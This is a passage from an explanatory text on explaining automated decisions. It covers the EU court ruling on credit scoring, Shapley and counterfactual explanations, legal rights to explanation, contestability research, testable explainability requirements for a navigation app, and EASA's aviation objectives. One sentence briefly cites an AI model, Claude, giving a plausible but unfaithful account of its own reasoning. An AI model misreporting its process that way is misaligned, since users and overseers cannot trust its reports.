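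The decision became final, but the agency sent CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, thought the agency had already done enough, so CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose at least the data about CK that it had used, its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the agency disclosed.

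The information CK received showed that she had very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had evidently reached the opposite result. The explanation was therefore probably unfaithful as well as incomplete. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what explanation the agency had to give her.

### What the Court required

On 27 February 2025 the Court held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation. Lawyers had argued about this for years, because the regulation mentions an explanation only in its introductory recitals, not in its binding articles. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively use their GDPR rights to give their view of an automated decision and contest it unless they understand the reasons for it.

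The agency must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can tell which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. It left that judgement to the Vienna court because, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it interprets EU law and does not decide the dispute itself.

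The ruling affects both design options compared in earlier sections. A lender with an interpretable model still has to write an explanation, since sending a customer all the model's graphs would be much like sending the formula. A lender with a black box has to be careful with surrogate models, because the words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness. But the Court set no test of faithfulness and did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. CK could tell that something was wrong because her explanation contradicted the refusal, but someone who receives a false explanation consistent with the refusal would not have that clue.

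Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see, but may not withhold everything. This goes further than the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS, but the person affected may still never see the formula.

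### Dividing the lost points

Suppose an applicant for a phone contract needs a score of at least 90. Everyone starts with 100 points. A low income alone lowers the score by 10 points and an unpaid debt alone lowers it by 20, but having both lowers it by 40, because a debt is harder to repay on a low income. The applicant has both and scores 60.

The lender wants to say how many of the 40 lost points are due to each fact. The answer depends on which fact the lender counts first. If it starts with income, income accounts for 10 points and debt for the other 30. If it starts with debt, each accounts for 20. A fact's Shapley value is the average number of points it accounts for over all possible orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort.

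| Order | Points lost to low income | Points lost to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 | 30 |
| Debt first | 20 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15 | 25 |

For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is their effect on the score. The last bracket is the effect i adds to that of S. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, it is always one half. The values always add up to the total effect, in this case 15 + 25 = 40.

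The number of sets doubles with each new input, so 20 inputs give more than a million. SHAP, a widely used method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, calculates or approximates Shapley values for machine learning models. It can explain a single decision or average the values over many decisions to give a global explanation.

A model usually can't run with an input missing, so SHAP replaces missing inputs with values from a comparison group, and the choice of group can change the answer completely. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with customers who all have the same debt as the applicant but a normal income. They score 80 and the applicant scores 60. Low income now accounts for the whole 20-point difference and debt for none of it, because everyone in the comparison has the same debt. Both calculations are correct, but a customer who sees only the second wouldn't learn that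 the debt mattered.

Shapley values also don't predict what would happen if the applicant's circumstances changed. Paying off the debt would raise the score by 30 points to 90, and the lender would approve the contract. But an applicant who reads that the debt lowered the score by 25 points might expect paying it off to raise the score only to 85, which would still be too low.

### Saying what would have changed the answer

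A counterfactual explanation gives this information directly. For the same applicant, it could read, "With the same income and no unpaid debt, your score would have been 90 and we would have approved the contract." With a normal income and the same debt, the applicant would score 80 and still be refused, so of the two facts, only the debt could change the decision by itself.

Software usually looks for a counterfactual by searching for an altered applicant x′ that solves

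minimise distance(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

where x is the real applicant. The distance needs a scale, and someone has to decide whether €500 less debt is a bigger or smaller change than being one year older. The closest change may also be useless to the applicant. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of telling people that the bank would have approved their loan if they had been 50 or younger. They can't act on this, whereas they could act on advice to cancel some credit cards. The explanation about age might still be valuable to someone who wants to complain of discrimination.

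Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations partly with the GDPR in mind, and the Court's suggestion about varying the data is very similar. But one counterfactual on its own would probably not satisfy the ruling. If the lender's model also used the applicant's address, the applicant would not learn this from the sentence about the debt, despite having a right to know which data went into the decision. A fuller answer would list the data, state the score and the minimum, rank the main factors and then give the counterfactual.

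### Three European rights and an older American one

EU law now contains three rights to an explanation that could apply to credit. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which replaces a 2008 directive, applies from 20 November 2026 (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
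|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who explains | The company that controls the data processing | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |
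| Content | The logic involved, its significance and its likely consequences | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
| Date | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | Originally 2 August 2026 |

The GDPR's rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems narrow, since a lender could have an employee sign each refusal. The Court had already widened it in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Górski points out that under the new directive, the assessment only has to involve automated processing. The directive also lets consumers ask for human intervention, give their own view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision.

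It is now unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so on a literal reading people may have been able to use it since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties. A lender could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply.

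Górski argues that Article 86 does not cover credit scoring, because its third paragraph limits it to cases where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the Consumer Credit Directive does so for loans. The argument is convincing for an ordinary consumer loan. But Article 86 applies "only to the extent" that other EU law does not provide the right, so it still covers any gaps, and CK's case could be one. A plain phone contract is probably not consumer credit, so the directive would not help her. If an employee at the operator had considered the score as one factor among several, the GDPR right might not apply either, and Article 86 would be her best remaining claim.

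Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. Its adverse-action notice must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot just write that the applicant's score was too low. The reasons must be factors it actually considered, but it doesn't have to explain how each one lowered the score. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

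A notice to the invented applicant could give two standard reasons from the regulation's sample form, excessive obligations in relation to income and insufficient income for the credit requested. It would be shorter and easier to produce than a European explanation, but it would not tell the applicant that paying off the debt would be enough to get approved. The reasons also depend on the comparison group, as SHAP values do. The commentary allows comparing an applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the minimum, or with all applicants, and the two methods can produce different reasons.

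### Understanding a refusal and proving it wrong

The Court tied the right to an explanation to the right to contest a decision. In several papers from 2026, researchers doubt that the usual technical explanations can help people do so. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish applicants who accept a refusal and want to know what to change before applying again from those who believe the lender has misjudged them and need evidence to contest it. Counterfactual explanations were mostly developed for the first group.

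To see why they are weak evidence, suppose that our applicant owes €3,000 and learns that the lender would have approved an otherwise identical person who owed €2,990. If the applicant is right that two such similar people should get the same decision, the lender has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if the applicant is right, the conflict shows only that there is an error somewhere among similar cases. The applicant's intuition can also be wrong. For example, a lender has a good legal reason to treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

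LIME, the method from the section on criminal risk scores, has the same weakness. It might show that, in cases similar to a particular applicant's, asking for a larger loan raises the chance of approval. The model's estimate for the actual applicant could still be correct, even though this pattern looks like a fault. In a footnote, Freiesleben and colleagues are even more critical of a variant of Shapley values. They conclude that it cannot reliably reveal even errors in similar cases, because it relies heavily on the model's outputs for people very unlike the applicant.

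They propose three kinds of evidence that should lead a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards.

- *Wrong data.* If the debt belongs to another person of the same name and the corrected score is 90, the lender has no reason left to refuse. To find this out, people need to see their data and test the model with corrected values.
- *Evidence the model ignored.* An applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. An employee could consider it, but a model with a fixed list of inputs cannot.
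- *Disagreement between equally good models.* Suppose that the lender could have chosen any of 100 models that are equally well supported, and 70 would refuse the applicant while 30 would approve. If refusing is correct, 30 models are wrong, and if approving is correct, 70 are. A model picked at random is therefore wrong about this person with a probability of at least 30 percent.

The third kind is the most original, but a lender could reasonably reply that the 30 percent describes the process of picking a model before one has been picked. It isn't the probability that this particular refusal is wrong, which also depends on how likely the applicant was to pay in the first place. Such disagreement is a good reason for a person to review the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision automatically.

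Despite the criticism of counterfactuals, they can help an applicant contest a refusal. The sentence "without the debt, we would have approved the contract" does not by itself show that the refusal was wrong, but it does show which entry is worth checking. An applicant who never had the debt can combine it with proof of that and win. The GDPR separately gives people the right to see their data and have errors corrected. Freiesleben and colleagues themselves argue that Europeans already have legal rights to some of the evidence they propose.

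*Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists what people still cannot do after receiving an explanation. A consumer refused because of a ratio cannot confirm that the lender calculated it correctly, test whether correcting a disputed debt would change the result, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. The paper proposes giving people the size of each factor's contribution, the threshold for approval and a way to test corrections. Audits of a whole system do not provide this, because a finding that the system disadvantages some group by 3 percent does not show whether a particular applicant's refusal was right.

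### Explanation or justification

Górski's more fundamental objection is that technical explanations describe how a system reached its result, while a consumer needs the reasons that justify it. He calls such explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that they comply with the law on paper without helping anyone. People expect a judge to explain a ruling by giving the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them to the outcome, not by reporting which neurons fired during the trial. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should not be able to do so either.

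He is especially critical of global explanations. A model may give income half the total weight across all customers, while one person's refusal depends on credit history. Courts in Amsterdam and Austria had accepted such overall weights as sufficient under the GDPR. The 2025 ruling makes that harder to defend because it requires the company to explain how it used the person's own data to obtain a specific result.

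Górski's comparison with judges makes it easy to overlook that a justification can be plausible but unfaithful, like Claude's account of carrying the 1. A bank employee could write a sensible argument for a refusal that has nothing to do with why the model gave a low score. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, with logical rules to limit invented facts. This could make the text more accurate about the applicant, but somebody would still have to check it against the model. The Court's phrase "actually applied" suggests that a lender needs both a justification for the refusal and evidence that the justification describes the real process.

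According to SmarterArticles, a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber finds that most academic work intended to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) takes a more favourable approach. A legal expert among its authors grouped the AI Act's provisions by what they require of an explanation, and the paper ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match those requirements. It leaves out how a company presents the result to the user, on the grounds that the law usually concerns content and a reasonable level of clarity. The ranking can help a team choose a method, but it can't show whether a refused customer would understand the result.

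### What legal experts made of the explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed actual explanations to experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. They contacted about thirty experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts took the role of internal legal adviser to a bank that used a random forest, which correctly classified 81.5 percent of the customers in a German credit dataset. Each expert saw a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations, for one customer whom the bank had correctly refused and another it had wrongly refused.

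| Explanation | What it showed | Could a customer use it to contest the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | Average importance of each input | Generally no |
| Local SHAP | Contribution of each input to one refusal | Opinion evenly divided |
| DiCE | Two similar customers whom the bank would have accepted | Yes, by a small majority |
| LORE | The rule behind the refusal and a rule that would lead to approval | Doubtful, with about half saying no |

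The experts preferred local explanations to global ones, which fits Górski's criticism. One pointed out that customers could use the DiCE examples to check that the bank had entered their data correctly, which is also why a counterfactual is useful to someone with a wrongly recorded debt. But most thought that neither DiCE nor local SHAP would let a customer check whether the decision was lawful and fair. Several struggled with the charts and asked for plain text. In the interviews, one expert called the explanations a good intermediate stage before a final product.

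The experts' judgements hardly differed between the correct and the wrong refusal. In the questionnaires, they saw no conflict between the explanations and the bank's interests, such as its intellectual property, but some raised possible conflicts in the interviews. This suggests that a lender can often give a useful local explanation without revealing its formula.

Nine participants are too few to settle whether a method complies with the law, and State and colleagues don't claim otherwise. All nine were lawyers, and the bank in the study was invented. The results are most useful as a warning about format. A bank that pastes a SHAP chart into a refusal letter is likely to confuse even specialists, and giving the same numbers in two sentences might be clearer.

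### What the lender's own staff must understand

When a customer asks for human intervention, the employee who reviews the case needs more than the letter contains. To correct an error, the employee has to see the data behind the score, recalculate the score with corrected values and consider facts that the model did not use. The employee also needs the authority to overturn the result, or the review will only repeat the refusal.

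Others in the bank need a global understanding of the model. Validators check whether it will still work when the economy changes, and managers decide how far to rely on it. Górski cites a study in which banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough. They used explainability mainly to improve their models and support their developers, and less to inform customers.

Bank supervisors are mostly concerned with whether a model could cause large losses. In 2025 the Financial Stability Institute, which advises supervisors as part of the Bank for International Settlements, noted that explanation methods such as SHAP can be inaccurate or unstable. It proposed that supervisors accept complex models that are harder to explain if they perform better and the bank manages the risks properly. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses, the safeguards could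 include limiting them to certain kinds of risk or setting a floor under their results. If a standard method requires €100 million of capital and a complex model only €60 million, a floor of 70 percent of the standard requirement would make the bank hold €70 million.

This is a sensible way to limit the damage from a model that nobody fully understands, and it fits the evidence that post-hoc explanations are often unreliable. But a capital floor protects the bank and its depositors, not a customer the model wrongly refuses. Nor would a supervisor's approval release the lender from its duty to explain the refusal to that customer, since the Court held that complexity is no excuse. A bank might reasonably use an opaque model to estimate losses across its whole portfolio and a readable one to decide individual applications.

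Canada's financial supervisor has taken a similar risk-based approach in Guideline E-23 on model risk, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to all models used by banks and insurers, including machine learning models. Institutions must keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one, and apply stricter checks and oversight to riskier models. How well this protects customers will depend largely on whether the rating measures the risk to them or only the risk to the institution. A model that approves phone contracts for €10 a month can hardly endanger a bank, but a person it wrongly refuses may have to go without a phone.

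## A navigation app: writing an explainability requirement that can be tested

A driver takes the same main road to work every day. One morning her navigation app directs her into side streets she doesn't know, because an accident has blocked the main road. The app gives no reason, so she may suspect a fault, ignore the instruction and get stuck behind the accident. Legal rights to an explanation hardly cover a decision this small, so whether she gets one depends on what the development team wrote in the app's specification.

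Suppose the team wrote, "The app shall be explainable." A programmer can't tell from this sentence what to build, and a tester can't tell whether the finished app complies. Requirements engineering is the work of turning such wishes into statements that programmers can build from and testers can check.

The driver could understand the app's method and still not know why it chose the side streets. The app adds up the expected travel times of the road sections on each route and picks the route with the lowest total. Suppose the main road takes 20 minutes on a normal day and 45 after the accident, while the side streets take 28. Anyone with these numbers can understand the choice, but the driver doesn't have them.

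### Who has to understand what

In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) observe that people who demand explainability often don't say exactly what they mean. Their definition, as summarised in *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026), has several parts that must be specified. A system is explainable if some means can produce, in a given context, an explanation that makes any representative member of a target group understand a given aspect of the system. The means can be the system itself, another program or a person.

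*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019), an earlier paper from the same circle, applies the idea to a car's navigation system. In its example, a route leaves the freeway and rejoins it at the next junction because of a reported accident. An engineer could find the reason in the log of traffic messages. An average driver could not, but might understand a symbol on the map at the place of the accident. Although the log and the symbol contain the same information, only the symbol explains the route to the driver.

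The word "representative" means that the system can still count as explainable if one driver who has never learned to read a map doesn't understand the explanation. The team must also decide who belongs to the group. If it includes deaf drivers, the team needs a second form of explanation, because those drivers can't hear a spoken message. The definition by Chazette and colleagues refers to an addressee rather than a typical member of a group.

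With the user and the situation filled in, the first revision reads:

> When the app directs a driver away from their usual route, it shall explain the change to the driver.

The content is still missing. In late 2018, Chazette and Schneider (2020), in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, asked people what a good explanation for an unexpected route would be. They sorted the 87 answers into 103 statements. About 53 percent of these concerned why the route had changed, 35 percent what information lay behind the change, and only 12 percent how the algorithm worked. The second revision therefore leaves the algorithm out:

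> When the app directs a driver away from their usual route because of a traffic event, it shall state what the event is, where it is, and the expected travel time on both routes.

### A quality of the app or one of its functions

Engineers traditionally divide requirements into two kinds. A functional requirement states what a system does, such as "the app shall calculate a route between two addresses". A non-functional requirement states a quality the system must have or a limit it must stay within, such as "the app shall calculate 95 percent of routes within two seconds".

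Most of the literature treats explainability as a non-functional requirement. *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (2025), a study from the navigation industry, says this is because explainability mainly makes users more satisfied and is not critical to what the software does. That reason is weak where the law requires an explanation, as it did for the customer refused a phone contract. In *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024) combine the perspectives of lawyers, users and machine learning engineers and argue that explainability should be classed as functional. Yet the same three researchers, in a later study with colleagues at a truck manufacturer, again call it a non-functional requirement.

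Much of the dispute disappears once a team goes into detail. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, describe how engineers translate an abstract quality into functions that help achieve it. For example, a smart home that should be comfortable might dim the lights when its owner is tired. For the navigation app, "drivers understand why their route changed" is a quality, and "the app states the event and both travel times" is a function meant to produce it. The team needs to write down both. Without the quality, the app could meet its requirement with a message that nobody understands, and the programmer needs the function to know what to build.

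### When an explanation gets in the way

Chazette and colleagues reviewed 229 papers and discussed the results with experts to catalogue 57 qualities that explainability can affect. Explanations can help users learn a system and help developers find faults, but they can also crowd the screen, take time to read, persuade people to follow wrong advice, expose trade secrets and raise development costs.

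Two of the harms, distraction and delay, matter especially to a driver. The catalogue lists distraction as a safety risk in critical situations. Delay can arise because the app has to calculate the usual route as well as the new one to give the usual route's travel time. If each calculation takes 0.3 seconds and the app runs them one after the other, the instruction comes 0.3 seconds later. That is harmless on a long straight road but less so just before a junction.

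The people Chazette and Schneider surveyed were aware of such costs. Asked about disadvantages, they most often mentioned unnecessary information, followed by annoyance and interference with using the system. Of the 107 respondents, 71 wanted explanations only on request and 30 only when something exceptional happened. A driver in traffic can't easily press a button to request one, and leaving a familiar route is exceptional. A short automatic message with more detail on request is a reasonable compromise, and the third revision adds its form and timing:

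> At least 20 seconds before the turn that leaves the usual route, the app shall give this information in one spoken message of at most 15 words and mark the event on the map. It shall give further detail only if the driver asks.

"Accident on Mill Road. Side streets take 28 minutes instead of 45" would fit.

In *Requirements on Explanations*, Chazette, Klös and colleagues (2022) developed a quality framework for this kind of work and tried it on a navigation app. The framework connects what an explanation depends on, what characteristics it should have and how to evaluate it. According to Leue and colleagues, the resulting explanations increased use, acceptance and satisfaction. These results are useful to the company, but a driver can be satisfied with a message and still misunderstand it.

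### Why people say they want explanations

In the same survey, 72 of 107 people said they would be interested or extremely interested in an explanation for the unexpected route. That question was about a pedestrian who uses public transport and checks routes on a phone. Only the 20 people who used a navigation system built into a car were also asked about a driver, and 19 of them were interested. Most respondents were from Brazil and comfortable with technology.

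Even a larger and more varied sample might give too high a figure. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, describe two biases in such questions. One is the "why-not mentality", in which people agree that they want an explanation because nothing in the question reminds them of the drawbacks. The other is hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say about an imagined situation and what they do in a real one. Chazette and Schneider report that people rarely wanted explanations in an earlier study, which used interviews and a diary of everyday use of services such as YouTube and Amazon.

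A team can reduce the problem by observing behaviour. It could add a "Why this route?" button for parked drivers and passengers and count how often they press it, or compare how many drivers follow a detour with and without the message. Researchers have also tried to detect the need for an explanation from bodily signals, but Obaidi and colleagues report that these are not yet reliable. App store reviews avoid the leading question because they are unsolicited, but they come from the few users who cared enough to write.

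### Ten properties of a well-written requirement

Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues found much more research on discovering what people need explained than on documenting those needs (*Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context*). Obaidi and colleagues at the University of Hannover worked on how to document them.

The researchers screened 70 papers and kept eight that dealt directly with the quality of requirements, including an international standard for requirements engineering. Interviews with three developers confirmed many of the properties found in the literature and added no new ones. The researchers dropped three of the 24 candidate properties because they overlapped with others or had little to do with wording. Twenty practitioners then rated the remaining 21 for usefulness. They rated nearly all of them highly, so they also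 had to pick the five most and five least important.

The final guideline has ten properties. For each property, the last column of the table gives an invented fault that it would catch in the navigation example.

| Property | Instruction to the writer | Fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguity | Use precise, measurable terms | "explain in good time" |
| Clarity | Write short, active sentences | The main point is in a subordinate clause |
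| Understandability | Use plain language and consistent terms | "detour" in one line, "diversion" in the next |
| Verifiability | Give criteria that someone can measure | "a user-friendly message" |
| Readability | Keep sentences short and words simple | One sentence of 70 words |
| Structuredness | Follow a template | A paragraph of loose notes |
| Singularity | Describe one aspect per requirement | Message content and map colours together |
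| Objectivity | Use checkable facts, not judgements | "an attractive symbol" |
| Terminological clarity | Define terms and expand abbreviations | "usual route" with no definition |
| Completeness | State actor, trigger, behaviour and outcome | Nothing on when the message comes |

Clarity, understandability and readability are hard to tell apart, so the list contains fewer than ten separate checks. Obaidi and colleagues left out correctness, although the practitioners often put it in their top five, because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement matches what users need. A requirement could therefore have all ten properties and still specify a message that no driver wants.

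By this standard the third revision still has faults. It combines content, form and timing, and it doesn't define "usual route". The team can split it up:

- *Definition*: A driver's usual route is the one they took on at least three of their last five trips between the same two places.
- *Content*: When the app directs a driver away from their usual route because of a traffic event, it shall state the event, its location and the expected travel time on both routes.
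- *Form*: The app shall give this information in one spoken message of at most 15 words.
- *Timing*: The message shall end at least 20 seconds before the turn that leaves the usual route.

The map symbol and the further detail on request would each get a line of their own.

Obaidi and colleagues also distinguish three ways to respond to a need for explanation, each with its own type of requirement. In a direct user reply, someone answers the user, for example through customer support. An in-app explanation gives information inside the app, as the spoken message does. A system adaptation changes the app so that the question no longer comes up. For example, the app could show both routes with their travel times and let the driver choose before setting off.

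*Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* uses a definition that fits the first type. Under this definition, a navigation app is explainable only if a member of the support team can help the user with a support article or an answer in the app store. Such help may satisfy someone who writes a complaint in the evening, but it comes far too late for a driver approaching a junction.

### What six engineers and eighteen developers could show

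The Hannover group built its guideline into a tool that uses GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The tool drafts a requirement from a user's complaint, scores it from 1 to 4 on each property and suggests corrections, and the engineer decides what to keep.

Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell 23.5 percent, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. A statistical model that allows for differences between people gave an estimated reduction of about 34 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0 to 57 percent.

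Eighteen software developers then compared the manual and tool-supported versions of 18 requirements. On a scale from −3 to +3, the median rating for how much the wording would help them implement the requirement was 1.5 for the manual versions and 2 for the tool-supported ones. For quality of wording, both medians were 1. Neither measure showed a statistically significant difference. When asked which version was easier to implement, the developers chose the manual one 107 times and the tool-supported one 124 times, and rated them equal 93 times.

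The time saving is plausible but uncertain, because everyone wrote by hand first and practice may explain part of it. The ratings don't show that the two kinds of requirement are equally good, since a study of 18 people could easily miss a moderate difference. They also don't test the guideline itself, because participants had it when they wrote by hand too. To find out whether the ten properties improve requirements, the researchers would need a group that writes without them and measurements from later in development, such as how often a programmer builds the wrong thing.

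The weakest results are informative despite the small numbers. One requirement written with the tool was for explanations that make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand", with no detail on which parts were hard or how to check for improvement. Another was for error-free quantities of juice in a shopping list, which concerns a bug rather than an explanation. In both cases the tool had only polished the wording of a vague or unsuitable complaint, and only someone who knew what the user meant could have fixed it.

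### Where a truck maker's engineers got stuck

The Hannover tasks took a minute or two each and started from a need that someone had already identified. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) followed eight practitioners at Daimler Truck through the whole process, using a real driver-assistance feature called Active Side Guard Assist. The participants thought aloud while they applied three established techniques at each of three stages.

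The first stage was elicitation, or finding out what people need. The participants used interviews, brainstorming and an analysis of the driver's tasks, but they didn't agree on what an explanation was. In brainstorming, they drifted to familiar subjects such as performance and safety, which they found more concrete and easier to measure. Those are usually classed as non-functional requirements too, so that classification can't be the only reason engineers neglect explainability.

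In the specification stage, the participants wrote the needs down as structured sentences, diagrams of how people use the system, and graphs of how goals support or obstruct each other. The sentences overlapped with requirements for fairness and transparency, and the participants didn't know how to make them testable. The usage diagrams had no good place for a concern that affects many functions at once. The graphs showed trade-offs but were hard to manage.

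These problems continued during validation, when the participants checked whether the requirements described what people needed. They often discussed the wording instead of whether an explanation would help a driver. A check against regulations stalled because the legal terms were abstract and no lawyer was present.

The results are preliminary and come from one company. Only two or three people used each technique, so the study can't show which is best. But it does describe a plausible chain of causes, in which a team that never agrees on what the driver should understand has nothing to test at the end.

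### Adding the acceptance criterion

Leue and colleagues outline such a test in their proposed definition, under which information counts as an explanation only if it is provably correct and measurably helps a representative of the target group understand. They also list a general requirement for explainability and nine more specific ones, on matters such as the content, presentation, timing and scope of explanations. In one of their two invented scenarios, which resembles the driver's, a passenger in an autonomous car learns that roadworks have made her usual route slower before she notices the change herself.

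Two scenarios written by the researchers themselves can illustrate the list but hardly confirm it. A navigation app also can't offer provable correctness. Its traffic reports may be out of date, and Leue and colleagues concede that a model of a system's surroundings is always a simplification. If the police reopened Mill Road five minutes ago, "accident on Mill Road" is still a faithful account of why the app chose the side streets, but it is no longer true of the road. The team can test faithfulness on its own computers, but it needs a separate requirement for how old a traffic report may be.

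The erasure test described earlier can be used here. A tester takes 200 recorded route changes, deletes the events named in each message from the traffic data and recalculates the route. In the example, deleting the accident cuts the main road from 45 minutes to 20, faster than the 28 minutes on the side streets, so the app returns to the usual route. If roadworks would still keep the main road at 32 minutes, the app stays on the side streets after the accident is deleted, and the message should have named both causes. The criterion could be that the app returns to the usual route in at least 195 of the 200 cases.

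The team has to test on people whether the message is understood, and asking them what they think of it is not enough, as the beer-review experiment showed. The team could put drivers in a simulator and ask them afterwards why the route changed and what would have happened if they had stayed on the main road. As in the apartment experiments, a comparison group should drive without the explanation, since some people will guess that there was an accident.

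The number of drivers matters. If 17 out of 20 answer correctly, the result is 85 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 64 to 95 percent. With 85 out of 100, it narrows to about 77 to 91 percent. A team that wants to be reasonably sure that three quarters of its drivers understand the message therefore needs something closer to the larger test. The acceptance criteria could read:

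- *Faithfulness*: In at least 195 of 200 recorded route changes, deleting the named events makes the app choose the usual route again.
- *Understanding*: At least 85 of 100 drivers in a simulator correctly state why the route changed and whether the usual route would have been slower.
- *Safety*: Drivers who hear the message miss no more turns and brake no later than drivers who hear only the turn instruction, within margins fixed before the test.

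All the numbers in the requirement are choices. A wrong explanation of a detour delays a driver by a few minutes, so 85 percent may be enough. An ambulance crew might need a higher percentage and a shorter message.

### What standards can supply

A team can take some of its categories from an existing standard. Leue and colleagues point to IEEE 7001-2021, a transparency standard for autonomous systems from the engineers' association IEEE. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 separately for different groups, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators, so a developer can aim for a higher level for investigators than for the public.

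In the draft that members of the working group described in 2021, the first level for users calls for documentation such as a manual, and the second for interactive training. At the third level, users can ask the system why it just did something, and at the fourth, what it would do in a situation they describe. The fifth calls for continuous explanations that adapt to the user. A "Why this route?" function would be at the third level, and an answer to "What if I stay on the main road?" at the fourth. A tester can check whether the app has such a function, but its presence doesn't show that drivers understand the answers, so the team would still need the simulator.

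ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, describes which approaches to explainability and interpretability can serve the aims of different groups over the life of a machine learning model or AI system. It can give engineers, lawyers and customers a common vocabulary, which the participants at Daimler Truck lacked. It helps teams choose methods but doesn't set a pass mark for a particular product. For that, a team has to rely on its own criteria or on rules for its industry, such as the numbered objectives in European aviation guidance.

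## Aviation: Europe's numbered explainability objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decides whether aircraft and their equipment are safe enough to fly. In March 2024 it published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Nineteen of the paper's objectives, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-19, concern explainability. Most of them state what an applicant, the company seeking approval for a system, should do.

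The Concept Paper is not law. EASA describes the paper's objectives as a first usable set, neither definitive nor detailed, and doesn't promise to approve a system that meets them. But the agency can apply them in individual certification projects, and companies can use them to prepare until formal rules exist. The objectives cover only models that finish learning before approval, not models that keep learning in flight.

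### How much the system decides

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority people give them. The need for explanation during operation depends on the level.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example | Explanation the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, with better information | Display that points out nearby aircraft | No more than existing cockpit rules require |
| 1B | The person, with help in choosing | Assistant that proposes a diversion airport | Enough to support the decision |
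| 2A | The system does predefined tasks, and the person can always override it | Automatic set-up for landing | Enough to work with it |
| 2B | Person and system share a goal and divide the tasks as they go | Virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to discuss and agree on a plan |
| 3A | The system, with a person who steps in when needed | One operator on the ground with several drones | Enough to decide whether to override |
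| 3B | The system alone | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no user |

Issue 2 sets objectives only for Levels 1 and 2. The need for operational explanation grows with the system's authority until no human operator remains to read the explanations. Even at Level 3B, engineers and accident investigators would have to find out what the system did.

### Two audiences and two things to explain

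EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It divides explainability by audience.

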